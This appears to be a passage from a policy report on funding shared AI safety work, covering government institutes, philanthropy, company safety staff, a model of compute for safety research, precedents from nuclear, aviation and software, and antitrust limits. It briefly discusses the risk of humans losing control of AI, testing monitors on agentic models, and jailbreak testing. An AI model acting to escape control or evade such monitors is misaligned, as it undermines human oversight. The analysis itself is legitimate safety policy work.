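| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million | 2026/27 | UK government | Model testing, research and grants |
| CAISI | $10–11 million | Fiscal 2026 | US government | Model testing and standards |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million in total | Announced February 2026 | Governments, companies and philanthropists, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | Alignment research: 60 projects in a first round, with a second to follow |
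| AI Security Institute Challenge Fund | £5 million in total | Opened March 2025 | UK government | Security research, up to £200,000 per project |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million in total | Launched October 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists | Independent research, especially on testing |
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | About $40 million | One call for proposals in 2025 | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Technical safety research |
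| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $34 million | 2025 | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | Grants to non-profits, mostly for work on AI |

News reports, such as Mint's, usually put the UK institute's budget at about £66 million a year, but that figure is for 2025/26 only. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which funds the institute, has since allocated £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in total, "to maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). The budget falls by 9% and then stays flat. With 2% inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27.

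The US centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress's instructions allow "up to" that amount out of at least $55 million for AI work at NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. A letter from members of the House gives the same two figures (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives NIST's own, slightly higher figure of $11 million and reports that the administration has requested $28 million for the centre for fiscal 2027. The same request would cut total funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million.

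Reporters disagree about how far the US centre's funding is behind the UK institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the UK institute has almost six times the US centre's funding and more than three times its staff, while the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Since £60 million is roughly $80 million, one-eighth is closer.

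The Alignment Project, which the UK institute leads, is the clearest case of companies paying for research they won't own. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million total. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services as backers, but not the amount each gave. The total covers more than one round of grants, so it isn't an annual budget. Some of it may also come from the institute's own £60 million or £66 million, so adding up the table's rows could count that money twice.

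### Counting the philanthropic money

In November 2025 Fortune (2025) reported on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, who had found that a small circle of donors provided more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI. The donors included Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX exchange. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt put related funding at nearly $3 billion.

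That total is many times the annual budgets in the table, but it can't be compared with them because it accumulates over many years and measures something else. Weiss-Blatt's earlier work maps hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or even a moratorium on advanced AI. A campaign for a moratorium may or may not make the world safer, but it doesn't give a developer a better test or a stronger filter.

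Double-counting is a serious risk in any such total because safety money often passes through several organisations. If a donor gives $10 million to a foundation, the foundation passes it to a smaller fund, and the fund grants it to a research group, adding up what each organisation received gives $30 million, although only $10 million paid for research. Counting promised grants can also inflate a total, because some are never paid. FTX's charitable fund left some of its promised grants unpaid when FTX collapsed in 2022. To use an estimate like Weiss-Blatt's as a measure of shared safety goods, someone would have to count each dollar once, at its final recipient, and sort the money by year and purpose.

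### Support in kind and who controls it

Some of the largest contributions are model access and credits rather than cash. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so they can find and fix flaws in widely used software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in model credits, plus $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

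The cost of the credits to Anthropic depends on how it would otherwise have used the computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers. At that rate, $100 million of credits would cost about $15 million to provide. But Anthropic also reports that customers want more computing power than it has. If the credits displace paying customers, the company gives up closer to the full $100 million.

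Anthropic decides who gets into Glasswing, so access to the model is a club good. A repaired flaw in open-source software is a public good, because everyone who installs the update benefits. Restricting access keeps a dangerous tool away from attackers, but it also lets one company choose which defenders get help first.

Anyone with computing power and access to a model can run tests with Inspect, the testing framework the UK institute has published since 2024. The Alignment Project offers its researchers grants, computing power, and mentoring from the institute's scientists. By contrast, METR relied on free credits and access from OpenAI when it investigated the company over the Hugging Face attack.

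Government testers depend on others for access too. American developers don't have to listen to the US centre, according to Transformer. The White House controls what the centre can share. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials told the centre in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments of models, though it kept testing them. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the findings, while others hope being closer to the president will bring the centre more money.

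### Safety staff inside the companies

A Bloomberg columnist asked four AI companies how many people they employ on safety, and none gave a number. She then asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. In her column, which Mint republished, she reports that Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

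Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It counted people who work on aligning models with human values, on security, and on preventing harm to users' mental health. It also included some people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. The count could therefore include people who aren't really employees and miss staff who don't describe their work online.

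OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but again declined to give their own figures. xAI didn't respond. Anthropic objected that the estimate of 119 safety staff left out many people whose main job is reducing risk, because safety is part of all its key teams. The objection is reasonable, since the count depends heavily on how safety work is defined. When Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, it may have more than doubled its safety staff or hardly changed the number, depending on which of those jobs count. Even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff at all four companies, the true share would still be below 7%.

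Another approach is to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to classify the titles of companies' research as safety, capabilities or other. Its figures are hard to compare across companies because Google DeepMind's come from an index of papers, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's come from company websites. Counting publications also leaves out unpublished research, but this matters less for measuring shared safety goods, since unpublished research helps only the company that did it.

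Computing power is a third measure. Anthropic estimates that safety received 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company's draft prospectus did not disclose what it spends on safety research. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, Anthropic spent about $350 million on it in six months, more than four times what the UK institute gets in a year. This figure is rough because it applies one week's estimate to half a year and treats all internal use as research.

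Most of this in-house work probably makes Anthropic's own models safer, and other developers benefit only from what the company shares. A company can therefore have a large safety team and still contribute little to shared safety work.

### What would show that shared safety is underfunded

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, OpenAI spends the equivalent of the UK institute's annual budget in about 14 hours and the US centre's in less than two. Anthropic's deals for future computing capacity could cost up to $807 billion over ten years, although some are conditional, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

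These comparisons don't show how much safety work is worth doing. Companies use much of their computing power to answer customers' questions, and testing a model doesn't cost twice as much when its developer buys twice as many chips. A shared safety good is underfunded if spending another pound on it would prevent more than a pound's worth of harm. Three kinds of evidence would help establish that.

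The most direct evidence of a funding shortage is a record of good projects that funders refused for lack of money. Reviewers could score applications before they know the budget, and the fund could publish how many passed but got nothing. It should also check whether those projects went ahead anyway. The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won or missed grants from the US National Institutes of Health. They reported in 2011 that winning led to only about one extra publication over five years, probably in part because those who missed out found other money. According to DSIT, the Challenge Fund gives priority to work that would not happen without its support. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that the fund has £5 million to spend and a limit of £200,000 per project, which is enough for 25 projects at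 the limit.

DSIT announced the Alignment Project's 60 grants without saying how many good proposals went unfunded. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million but was willing to spend substantially more if it received enough strong applications. This suggests that good proposals are scarcer than money. If so, larger grant budgets will achieve little until more researchers enter the field.

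A second kind of evidence is tests that didn't happen because nobody was available to run them. An institute could record every test it cancels or cuts short, and whether the cause was too few staff, late access to the model or an instruction from superiors. The UK institute couldn't finish testing how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent, but any of these could have been the reason.

The staffing problem is better documented in the United States. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the centre would benefit from more resources and that government struggles to recruit people who could earn far more in industry. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre, though he thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million. He withdrew an amendment proposing that larger amount because nobody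 could yet say exactly what the centre needed.

The third kind of evidence is what extra money achieves. Raising the UK institute's budget from £60 million to £100 million would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a £10 billion accident by 0.4 percentage points, but nobody has measured whether it would. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. This is consistent with a better-funded institute finding more problems, but the two institutes also differ in their independence and in what the companies choose to report. Comparing what one institute finds before and after an expansion, with the same access to models, would be more informative.

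The argument that shared safety work is underfunded is strongest for the US centre. Its budget stayed flat for three years while the models it tests became much more capable, and both the administration and the sponsor of the bill want to increase it. A larger budget would solve only part of the problem, because if the centre still can't publish its assessments, only the government and the developers it tests will see the additional findings.

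### Gan's model of computing power for safety

In 2023 OpenAI promised Jan Leike's team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, but it broke up the team the next year. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed in *Science* in 2024 that developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates what extra computing power for safety might achieve and whether it should be taken from serving customers or from research on stronger models.

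The model covers one company during an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. At first the company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Gan assumes that without a change, the chance that people permanently lose control of AI is 75%, a figure from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries 25%.

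Safety research builds up knowledge, which lowers all later risk. If s is the share of computing power that goes to safety, the company learns at a rate proportional to

y(s) = ½ + ½ √(s / 5%)

At the starting safety share of 5%, half of the learning comes from watching the company's models in use, which needs no dedicated computing power. The other half has diminishing returns, so nearly tripling the share to 14.8% speeds up learning by only 36%.

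The 14.8% comes from Gan's limit on customers' losses, which is 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise receive during the period. Gan assumes that this value rises with the square root of computing power, so customers' share of computing power can fall from 45% to 45% × 0.885², or 35.2%. The remaining 9.8 points go to safety. A looser limit would give a higher safety share, so 14.8% is not an estimate of the ideal share.

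If the company spends a constant 14.8% on safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Spending more early and less later lowers the chance to 51% with the same loss to customers, because knowledge gained early reduces risk for longer. If the risk starts at 25%, the early-spending plan lowers it to 14%.

These results depend heavily on how well safety research works. Gan chose the research's productivity to match another judgement from the AI Futures Project, that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The table shows how the results change when this productivity or another assumption changes, with the safety share kept at 14.5%. The starting risk changes too, because the company already does some safety research.

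| Assumption | Risk with 5% for safety | Risk with 14.5% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research is 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% |
| Half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| A quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| The danger continues after the 18 months | 99.98% | 99.25% |

In the baseline, Gan finds it better to take the extra computing power from customers than from capability research. Slowing that research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for the finished model and for the computing power the research would free up. The answer reverses if customers couldn't use much of that freed power. It also reverses if capability research already uses more than about 64% of the total, because slowing it slightly then causes less delay.

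Anthropic may be above that threshold. Its accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that its extra safety work should take resources from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's own use of Claude. Tom's Hardware leaves out free users and estimates at least 66%, which is barely above the threshold and still includes internal use that may not be research.

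Gan assumes that a regulator can tell safety research from capability research, which is often difficult, and does not model how rivals would respond. The model also leaves out any benefit to other developers. If the company published its safety research, the same computing power would reduce risk elsewhere, which would strengthen the case for devoting more to safety research.

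## How other industries came to fund shared safety

Nuclear utilities, airlines and software companies all needed safety work that also helped their competitors, as AI developers do now, and each industry found some way to pay for it. The useful questions in each case are what the companies shared, who paid, what made them pay and what they got for the money.

### Nuclear power: peer inspection with an insurer behind it

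After the core melt at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government regulation. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) two months after that advice. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter in the report of the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes in detail how INPO works because the commission wanted oil companies to copy it.

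The utilities share inspections and the lessons from them. An inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for a single inspection. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks, spends two weeks on the site and then takes a week or two to review its findings. At the time of the oil spill report, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. When a team learned something useful to other plants, INPO posted it on a private website without saying which nuclear site it came from.

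The utilities pay dues based on how many sites and reactors they own. In 2010 INPO's budget was $99 million for 104 reactors, or a little under $1 million each. A large reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about that much in a day, so a utility that avoids one day's outage per reactor each year covers its dues. The budget is now about $110 million, according to a section INPO wrote in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. After inflation, that is roughly a quarter less than in 2010, but utilities also lend staff, including an estimated 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

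INPO can't fine anyone, so it relies on comparison. It grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites get a 1, and 10 to 15% get a 3 or 4. A 5 means that the site must shut down, and INPO last gave one in the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives, 26 of them in 2011, and shows them every site's grade. A chief executive whose site gets a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot. At dinner that evening, INPO announces only the sites with a 1.

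Insurance adds a financial penalty. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities jointly own, insures them against plant damage, decontamination costs and power interruptions. It charges less for sites with top INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL how it planned to arrange equally good oversight, and NEIL's board would soon discuss dropping the utility's cover. No utility had tried this by 2011. At that time, NEIL could look at the grades in INPO's office but could not take copies. INPO now gives NEIL copies of the evaluation reports.

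INPO's best-known success also involved the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down in 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure had failed for more than two years before the NRC acted, though *Changing Business as Usual* presents Peach Bottom as the moment when INPO proved its power.

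American nuclear plants run much better now than in 1979. They have far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and by 2011 the industry had cut what the oil spill commission calls its collective radiation accident rate to a sixth of the 1980s level. In 2022 the NRC placed 87 of 93 reactors in its highest performance category and none in the two lowest, according to Daily Energy Insider's *NRC assessment finds 87 of 93 U.S. nuclear reactors operating at highest safety and security performance*.

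It is much harder to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every American utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Later, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and a few companies bought many of the reactors. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these changes raised the plants' operating performance by about 10%. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams.

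The inspections also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over several years, during which both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant.

### Aviation: a neutral party for confessions

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no routine way to warn pilots at other airlines.

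The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports instead. The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Getting people to describe their own errors has always been a bigger obstacle than money.

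The FAA pays for that willingness with limited immunity. It waives the fine or suspension for a violation if:

- the violation was unintentional
- the person reported it to NASA within 10 days
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years

The FAA can still investigate the violation and put it on the person's record, but it may not use the report to do so.

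NASA is well suited to hold the reports because it knows aviation, can't punish anyone, and has no airline to protect. Its analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, can phone the person who filed a report to ask for details. They then remove the names and send back a dated slip, which the person can show to the FAA as proof of having reported in time. But NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the names included. The other reports go into a database that anyone can search, so their lessons are a public good, whereas INPO keeps its findings for members.

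The database is useful for learning how mistakes happen, but not how often. If reports of one kind of error rise from 200 to 400 in a year, the error may have become twice as common, or a new radar alarm may have started catching pilots, which gives them a reason to report. Pilots who think nobody noticed have less to gain from the immunity. 400 honest reports of separate incidents show only that the error happened at least 400 times.

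Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but the reports are only one possible cause. After the 1974 crash, the FAA also required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground, which addressed that kind of accident.

Collecting warnings also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close there 85 times in a little over three years. Pilots had described some earlier encounters in reports to NASA, but the people who could have changed the helicopter route did not act on these warnings.

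### Software: a fund after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free program that websites use to encrypt their traffic. In April 2014 researchers announced that it had contained a serious flaw, which they called Heartbleed, for about two years. The flaw was in a feature that let one computer test whether another was still connected by sending it a short message to repeat. OpenSSL did not check that the message was as long as the sender claimed, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and get back whatever else was in the server's memory, including passwords. About half a million websites were vulnerable. Thieves used the flaw to steal around 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

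Some of the world's richest companies depended on OpenSSL, but the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. It earned more from contracts, but these were mostly for features, and nobody paid for a thorough review of the code.

Less than three weeks after the announcement, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, launched a fund for neglected projects. About a dozen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each promised $100,000 a year for three years. No law required them to contribute, but the sum was tiny for them, and Heartbleed had just shown how much trouble a neglected project could cause. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. James Walden, a computer scientist, reported in 2020 that OpenSSL had more active developers and better security practices than before Heartbleed.

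The money went mainly to projects already known to be important. In December 2021 researchers announced an even more dangerous flaw in Log4j, a widely used program maintained by volunteers. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in xz, a compression tool, hidden there by someone who had spent more than two years winning the trust of its overworked maintainer. Companies are still trying to close such gaps, most recently through Project Glasswing. An emergency fund can rescue one shared good without fixing the incentives that left it underfunded.

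### CVE: one catalogue and one payer

The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. Heartbleed, for example, is CVE-2014-0160. The shared number lets software makers, scanning tools and security staff refer to the same flaw without confusion. MITRE, an American non-profit, has run the catalogue since 1999. The US government pays for it, now through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, and anyone can use it for free.

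In April 2025 MITRE warned that its funding for the CVE programme was about to run out. CISA then used an option in the $57.8 million contract to extend it by 11 months, to 16 March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reports that other organisations were already preparing replacements by then. Several members of the programme's board created a CVE Foundation, which wants an international non-profit to run the catalogue with money from several sources. The European Union opened its own database in May 2025, as The Record notes.

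CISA replied that splitting up or privatising the catalogue, or letting industry capture it, would destroy trust and endanger lives. When one government pays, nobody has to press free-riders to contribute, but a single budget decision can stop the whole service. A service with several funders could survive the loss of one, though each would be tempted to let the others pay, and two databases could give the same flaw different names.

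The minutes of the CVE Board (2026) recorded in January 2026 that the programme faced no funding cliff in March and that planning extended well beyond that date. But when a board member asked again to see MITRE's contract, the programme's secretariat could not provide it. ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* reports that the new contract's exact terms remain unclear even to the board. Outsiders therefore can't tell how secure the funding is.

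Congress may give the programme a firmer basis. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* that supporters planned in June to amend the 2027 defence bill to write CISA's role into law. In *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, he reports that by August officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt.

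The workload is also growing. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that the programme had published over 67,000 new entries for the year by mid-September 2026, or about 1,800 a week, partly because AI is helping people find flaws. CISA had just published a plan to improve the entries' quality. One expert complained that the plan did nothing about the large and growing share of entries that don't identify the affected software in machine-readable form. Another pointed out that CISA could already publish many of the proposed measures of success but doesn't.

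### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

The table compares four conditions that might explain why people paid.

| Condition | INPO | Aviation reports | OpenSSL fund | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shocking failure came first | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One member's failure hurts the others | Strongly | Partly | Partly, since many used the same code | Little |
| An insurer or regulator adds force | Both | Regulator | Neither | Neither |
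| Few contributors | 26 utilities in 2011 | No | About a dozen companies | One government |

Three of the schemes began after a shocking failure, though not necessarily a deadly one. Neither Three Mile Island nor Heartbleed caused immediate deaths. Companies seem to act when a failure threatens their business. Three Mile Island put the future of nuclear power in doubt. The break-ins of 2026 made OpenAI and Anthropic pause some of their work, but they have not put any developer's future in doubt. CVE is a more encouraging example because it began with an everyday problem. Security tools used different names for the same flaw, so customers could not compare the tools. AI developers could also start with something mundane but useful, such as common names for types of attack.

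Shared reputation is a weaker incentive in AI than it was in nuclear power. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the oil spill commission's argument that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on its worst performers. In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies. One utility's accident could turn the public against all of them, but it could not bring the others new customers. An AI company's customers can switch to a rival within a day, so the rival may gain from an accident at that company.

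Competition creates other obstacles. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* observed that when executives from competing oil companies act together, they risk breaking antitrust law and worry about exposing trade secrets. INPO forbids members to use its information for competitive advantage. Some utilities now compete, but NRC's report describes them as still willing to share, so an established scheme can survive competition. AI developers would have to build one while already competing, and a detailed account of why a model misbehaved may reveal how its developer trained it.

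The clearest difference between strong and weak schemes is whether someone outside the group can enforce them. *Changing Business as Usual* gives two examples of schemes without outside enforcement. From 2004, American regulators let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, and the regulators' chairman called it "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it during the 2008 financial crisis. Electric utilities promised to manage toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan, and the government held back from regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

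AI developers have no equivalent of NEIL, and copying it would be hard because NEIL insures utilities against damage to their own plants. A meltdown destroys an expensive reactor and endangers people nearby, so the insurer and the public want much the same precautions. If someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the developer's data centres will be unharmed, so an AI insurer would have to cover harm to other people. That harm can cost far more than the developer's assets are worth.

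A regulator could waive penalties for honest mistakes with AI that staff promptly report to a neutral body, as the FAA does for pilots. Plans for AI incident reporting are at an early stage. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a House defence bill that would cover only the Defense Department's own systems.

AI's main advantage is its small number of contributors, because only a few companies train the most capable models. If five of them shared a budget the size of INPO's, each would pay $22 million a year, which is what OpenAI expected to spend on computing in about four hours of 2026. Cost is therefore not a serious obstacle. It would be harder to keep every developer in the scheme, because a newcomer can download a capable AI model and modify it, whereas a nuclear plant requires a licence and years of construction.

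Some of those companies also work under rival governments. Nuclear power offers some hope that they can still cooperate. In May 1989, three years after Chernobyl, Soviet and Western operators met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which inspects plants much as INPO does. But INPO reports that US export controls have recently limited what it can share with the association. Governments have more reason to restrict information about AI, because a model that can break into computers is more valuable to an army or a spy agency than advice on running a power plant.

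### Too few cases

We can't tell from four schemes which of these conditions is necessary, because several usually occurred together. INPO followed a frightening accident, and its few members had a shared reputation, an insurer and a strong regulator, so we don't know whether it would have worked if one of these conditions had been missing.

These schemes are also well known because they lasted. If 30 industries had a shocking accident and only three then built a lasting scheme, all three successes would have followed an accident, but an industry's chance of success after an accident would be only 10%. Nobody has a full list of the industries that had an accident and did nothing.

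Failures and doubtful cases are therefore especially useful. After the deadly Bhopal leak of 1984, chemical companies created a safety programme called Responsible Care. They shared a damaged reputation, and *Changing Business as Usual* reports that their executives put pressure on companies that did not comply. Yet Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that American members had improved their environmental performance more slowly than chemical companies outside the programme. At that time the programme did not require outside inspections.

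King and Lenox could make that comparison because some companies had stayed out, and members and non-members alike had to report their toxic emissions to the government. If only some AI developers join a shared scheme at first, researchers could test it the same way, provided both groups have to report the same kinds of incidents.

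## What AI developers and governments have agreed, and what they have done

AI developers have signed many agreements since 2023, but signing is weak evidence of better conduct. American chemical companies that joined Responsible Care, their industry's voluntary environmental and safety program, improved more slowly than companies that didn't. For each AI agreement, it is therefore useful to know who joined, what they promised, who checks and what happened next.

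### Cooperation that pays each company directly

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. Members back the AI Safety Fund, and in 2025 they agreed to tell one another about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. The Forum can't inspect or fine a member. Much of its published work is technical guidance, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 on a shared framework for jailbreaks.

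In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some of the outer safeguards relaxed and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models invent facts, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Each company received a skilled outside test in exchange for testing the other's models. But all the models were already on the market, so the results could not delay their release, and neither company had to repeat the exercise.

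Companies also cooperate against a common threat to their business. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through the Forum about adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the answers of a better one. Each company benefits from the others' warnings and can share its own without revealing anything embarrassing.

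Companies find it harder to warn others about their own failures. Google's breaches in May became public only in September, although a shared test contractor had exposed other developers to the same problem. Exchanges within the Forum are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether its members warned one another sooner.

### How competition law can deter safety work

Companies often cite competition law as a reason for caution. In the United States, it could discourage cooperation in the following way:

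1. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court can infer an agreement from what competitors say and do, even if they never wrote one down.
2. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal without weighing their benefits. They usually do weigh the benefits of joint research or technical standards.
3. Safety is a poor excuse for suppressing competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings.
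4. Customers who prove that an illegal agreement harmed them can collect three times their loss.
5. A company's lawyers compare that possible loss with a small share in a public benefit, and may advise the company to stay away.

Suppose a joint safety study is worth $5 million to a company, but there is a 1% chance that customers sue over it and prove a loss of $300 million. With triple damages, the expected cost is $9 million, so the company stays out. A 1984 law limits damages to the actual loss if companies notify the government of a joint research project. That would lower the expected cost to $3 million, so the company would take part.

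The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Telling a rival about a new jailbreak doesn't reduce what either company sells, while a joint pause in development does. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. In a comment to American regulators, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, similarly proposes asking whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation.

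Because of this distinction, two apparently contradictory company statements from September 2026 could both be right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the talks seemed to concern safety work, not a wider agreement to slow down.

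Within days, four consumers sued, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had agreed to slow AI development (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company would not wait for one. The claim may fail, since companies can support the same idea without agreeing to anything. Even so, the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to discourage such statements.

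The government has given AI companies little reassurance about coordinating with each other. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said his team discussed information-sharing among AI companies "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant, but not with unlawful collaboration* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and that the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". A moat here is a barrier that keeps smaller competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request a ruse.

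A narrower proposal would avoid some of these objections. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff want to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. The proposal would protect companies when they share warnings, but not when they make an agreement to slow AI development together. According to Asianet Newsable, supporters have added the proposal to the annual defence bill.

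Under existing law, companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter to learn in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that they have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Companies began sharing information about model copying without waiting for Congress, which supports his argument. Fear of competition law may well have prevented some cooperation, but it can't explain why companies cooperate much more readily when each of them profits.

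### Promises to slow down

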